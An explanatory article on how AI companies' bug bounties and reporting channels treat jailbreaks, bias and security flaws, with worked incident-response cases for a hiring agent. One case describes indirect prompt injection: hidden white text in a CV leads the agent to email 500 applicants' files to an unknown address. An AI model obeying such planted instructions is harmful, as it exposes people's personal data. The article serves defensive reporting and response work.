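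Under the rules described in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, an attacker must also be able to abuse the flaw, and there must be clear steps to fix it, because OpenAI won't pay for "general product improvements". A biased ranking fails the first condition and usually the second. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm, but these also need a specific fix. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

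The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff a lot of work, since five tries have about a 97% chance of reproducing an attack that works half the time. But attackers can keep trying until a much less reliable attack succeeds, so a deployer shouldn't apply the same rule to the reports it receives.

OpenAI makes an exception to its exclusion of jailbreaks when the possible harm is severe enough. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, whose participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Getting a model to write an insult and getting it to give dangerous biological advice both mean overcoming its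 refusals, but only the second earns anything. (Security flaws can earn more than either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings.)

The biology programme also has a fixed test, so it is easy to tell who has passed. A provider could set a similar test for bias and pay anyone who finds a gap above a stated size in a stated number of matched pairs.

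Google excluded content problems from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct people with concerns about content to the feedback tool inside each product. They explain that the tool records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. They add that the remedy is long-term training of the whole model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content problems.

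Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. An attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in others. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo of Google, says the programme covers data leaks and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the agent through material it reads, such as the CV with hidden text. SecurityWeek's list of exclusions, which includes prompt injection, is therefore too broad.

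In 2024 Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to decide which ones are duplicates when only the first reporter gets paid, and there may be infinitely many of them. Duplicates are also hard to identify in reports of bias, because reports about two different vacancies may concern the same preference in the model. But the first reason doesn't apply to a biased ranking, which harms people other than the user. The feedback tool doesn't help rejected applicants, who never see the product, and the recruiters who do see it are unlikely to notice the bias.

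Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws in its AI systems. A prompt injection that lets an attacker extract another user's data is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of content-related issues and decides only whether each is in scope for investigation. The content categories include hate speech, inappropriate language and fairness, which covers unequal treatment and biased outcomes. The biased ranking fits the fairness category, but Microsoft focuses on finished services, so it might decide that a report from a firm that built its own agent is out of scope.

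The original version, which Microsoft announced in 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, had no categories for content. If only the attacker saw a manipulated response, the flaw was out of scope, and Microsoft referred researchers to product feedback. Microsoft rated a flaw as more severe if the manipulated response affected decisions about other people. An applicant who tricked the agent into a better ranking would thus have exposed a vulnerability, but a ranking that was skewed from the start would not have counted as one. Now that Microsoft has named fairness as a category, researchers can at least report such rankings under it.

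The table shows roughly what would happen to reports of the three failures if the screening agent were each company's own product.

| Failure | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranks for one ethnic group | Usually no reward | Product feedback, no reward | Fairness issue, no severity rating |
| Insulting rejection email | Usually no reward | Product feedback, no reward | Language or hate speech issue, no severity rating |
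| Hidden text in a CV releases other applicants' files | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | Up to $15,000 before bonuses | Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything |

### What happens to reports of bias

Clear rules help with security flaws because researchers know what to look for and engineers get a specific fault they can isolate, repair and retest. OpenAI's security programme rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities in its first three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI in its first year of paying for them, and about one in six led a product team to act, a rate similar to its other programmes'. These figures don't show how quickly the companies fixed the flaws or what happened to reports about content.

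Someone who reports bias may get no reward, no deadline and no public record. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's form for security flaws came with arrangements for sharing reports and disclosing them publicly, but its form for reporting content had neither. Google will automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after each fix and expects the first reports to appear in early 2027. Even if Google applies this rule to its AI programme, it will not automatically publish reports that earn no reward.

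Outside evaluators make a similar distinction. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, generally publishes security vulnerabilities within 60 days of notifying the developer. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it handles behavioural flaws such as hate speech case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or keep people from choosing a safer product.

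On those criteria, it often makes sense to publicly disclose a hiring model's bias at once. Keeping a security flaw secret gives the developer time to fix it before attackers learn of it. Disclosing a hiring bias might lead a few applicants to adapt their CVs to it, but every employer that uses the model needs to know about it.

A deadline for an answer would probably help more than a reward. A provider can promise to say within 60 days whether it found the same gap and what it plans to do, even though it can't promise to remove the bias by then. A reward would also attract more of the generated reports that overwhelmed Google.

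### Shared reporting of AI flaws

A person who finds a flaw usually reports it to one company, even though other companies' models may have it too. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center", which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes as a sort of public clearing house for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Their survey a year later found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Only three of the 12 systems surveyed accepted anonymous reports, so a recruiter might be reluctant to report a flaw in their employer's agent.

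Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, a reporting system whose web form accepts any flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30. Reporters can download a machine-readable report and choose to send it to several developers, security bodies and incident databases at once.

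*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the site at its launch in July 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One destination is the platform of the CERT Coordination Center, which has long coordinated the repair of software flaws that affect several companies. The Center's experts can review a report, alert the affected companies and issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

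This should help with the hidden-text CV, since other companies may have built agents with the same weakness. It is less clear what a CVE number would identify when a racial gap appears with one firm's instructions but not with another's. Other employers could still test their own agents in response to the report.

El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that specialists doubt whether FLARE-AI can filter out irrelevant reports and whether bodies with enough authority to confirm the cases will support it. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early prototypes on real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

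Legislation might supply some of the authority. El Destape mentions a US bill under which NIST would write standards for reporting flaws and keep a central database. Another bill, from June 2026, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists the incidents the bill covers, which include stolen model weights, resistance to shutdown and capabilities for cyberattacks, but not biased decisions.

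### A report of biased ranking

Suppose a rejected applicant writes to the screening firm. The rejection came within minutes, while a friend with a similar CV and a different surname got an interview. The applicant suspects that ethnicity was the reason.

The firm confirms receipt the same day and tells the head of recruitment, who is responsible for this entry in the risk register. It saves both applications, everything the model received and produced for each, the scores, the agent's stored notes, and the versions of the model and the instructions. It also suspends any automatic deletion of these records. A recruiter who hasn't seen the agent's score then reads the rejected application. If the agent invented an employment gap or opened the wrong record, the firm can correct that decision immediately, but it still won't know whether the agent treats the whole group differently.

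The agent keeps running for now, because it makes about 1,800 rejections a month and would hardly ever run if every complaint stopped it. The head of recruitment checks whether the last matched-pair test covers the current version of the agent. The provider has updated the model since that test, so the firm runs 240 new pairs within a few days. The agent shortlists the first version in 72 pairs and the second in 54, a ratio of 0.75. It shortlists only the first version in 27 pairs and only the second in 9, so McNemar's statistic is (27 − 9)² / 36 = 9. A fair agent would produce a value at least that high less than once in 300 tests.

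The firm now stops the agent from ranking or rejecting anyone, and recruiters take over without seeing its scores. They also reconsider every applicant the agent has rejected since the update, if the vacancy is still open. The firm tells its legal team the result the same day, and the legal team decides whether the firm has to inform a regulator.

The developer also hears about the report that day and starts removing parts of the agent to find the cause. If the gap disappears when the developer empties the memory, the security team takes over, because someone may have planted a note there. If the gap persists when the model runs alone, the firm has to involve the provider and sends it the pairs, the results and the exact model version. The CVs in the pairs are invented, so sending them doesn't expose any applicant's data.

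The provider may take months to fix the bias, or may never fix it. The firm can return to the earlier model version if it is still available, or try another model. It can close the report when a new version of the agent passes the test on new pairs, with enough pairs that the whole uncertainty range lies within the firm's limit. It can also close the report by permanently removing ranking from the agent's tasks. In either case, the firm gives the applicant a new decision and an account of what it tested, found and changed.

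### A report of leaked data

In the second case, a recruiter looks through the agent's sent mail and finds a message to an unknown address with 500 applicants' files attached. The firm acts on this single incident before trying to reproduce it. Within minutes it cuts off the agent's access to the database and the mail tool, which also stops the screening. It doesn't restart the agent, because that could erase the notes and session memory that show what happened.

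The recruiter immediately alerts the head of security and whoever is responsible for data protection, because the legal deadlines for notifying regulators and applicants may already be running. The recruiter also tells the developer about the failure the same day, because the developer's other customers may use the same faulty query tool.

The most important evidence is the original CV file, because a printout or screenshot wouldn't show the white text. The firm also keeps the complete input to the model, the model's requests to the tools, the database and mail logs, the agent's memory, and a record of the permissions in force at the time. Only the investigators should have access to this evidence, since it contains the same personal data that leaked. They search it for other CVs with similar text and other messages to unknown addresses.

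The firm then runs the CV through a test copy of the agent with invented applicants in the database. The sent message already proves the leak, even if the first 50 runs don't reproduce it. The attack may work only rarely, or it may have relied on a note in the live agent's memory.

If the firm needs records that only the provider holds, it should tell the provider about the failure on the first day, before those records are deleted. Otherwise, it can wait until it has an example without personal data, then report as a separate flaw that the model follows instructions in hidden text.

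The firm can use the agent again without waiting for the provider. The developer changes the query tool so that it returns only the file of the applicant under review, and tests it by sending it forbidden requests without going through the model. The firm checks that every request fails, that the mail tool can no longer send attachments, and that the agent's memory contains no planted notes. It can then close the report of the leak and restart the agent, possibly within the week. The entry for the model's weakness stays open, because the model may still follow an instruction that another applicant hides in a CV.
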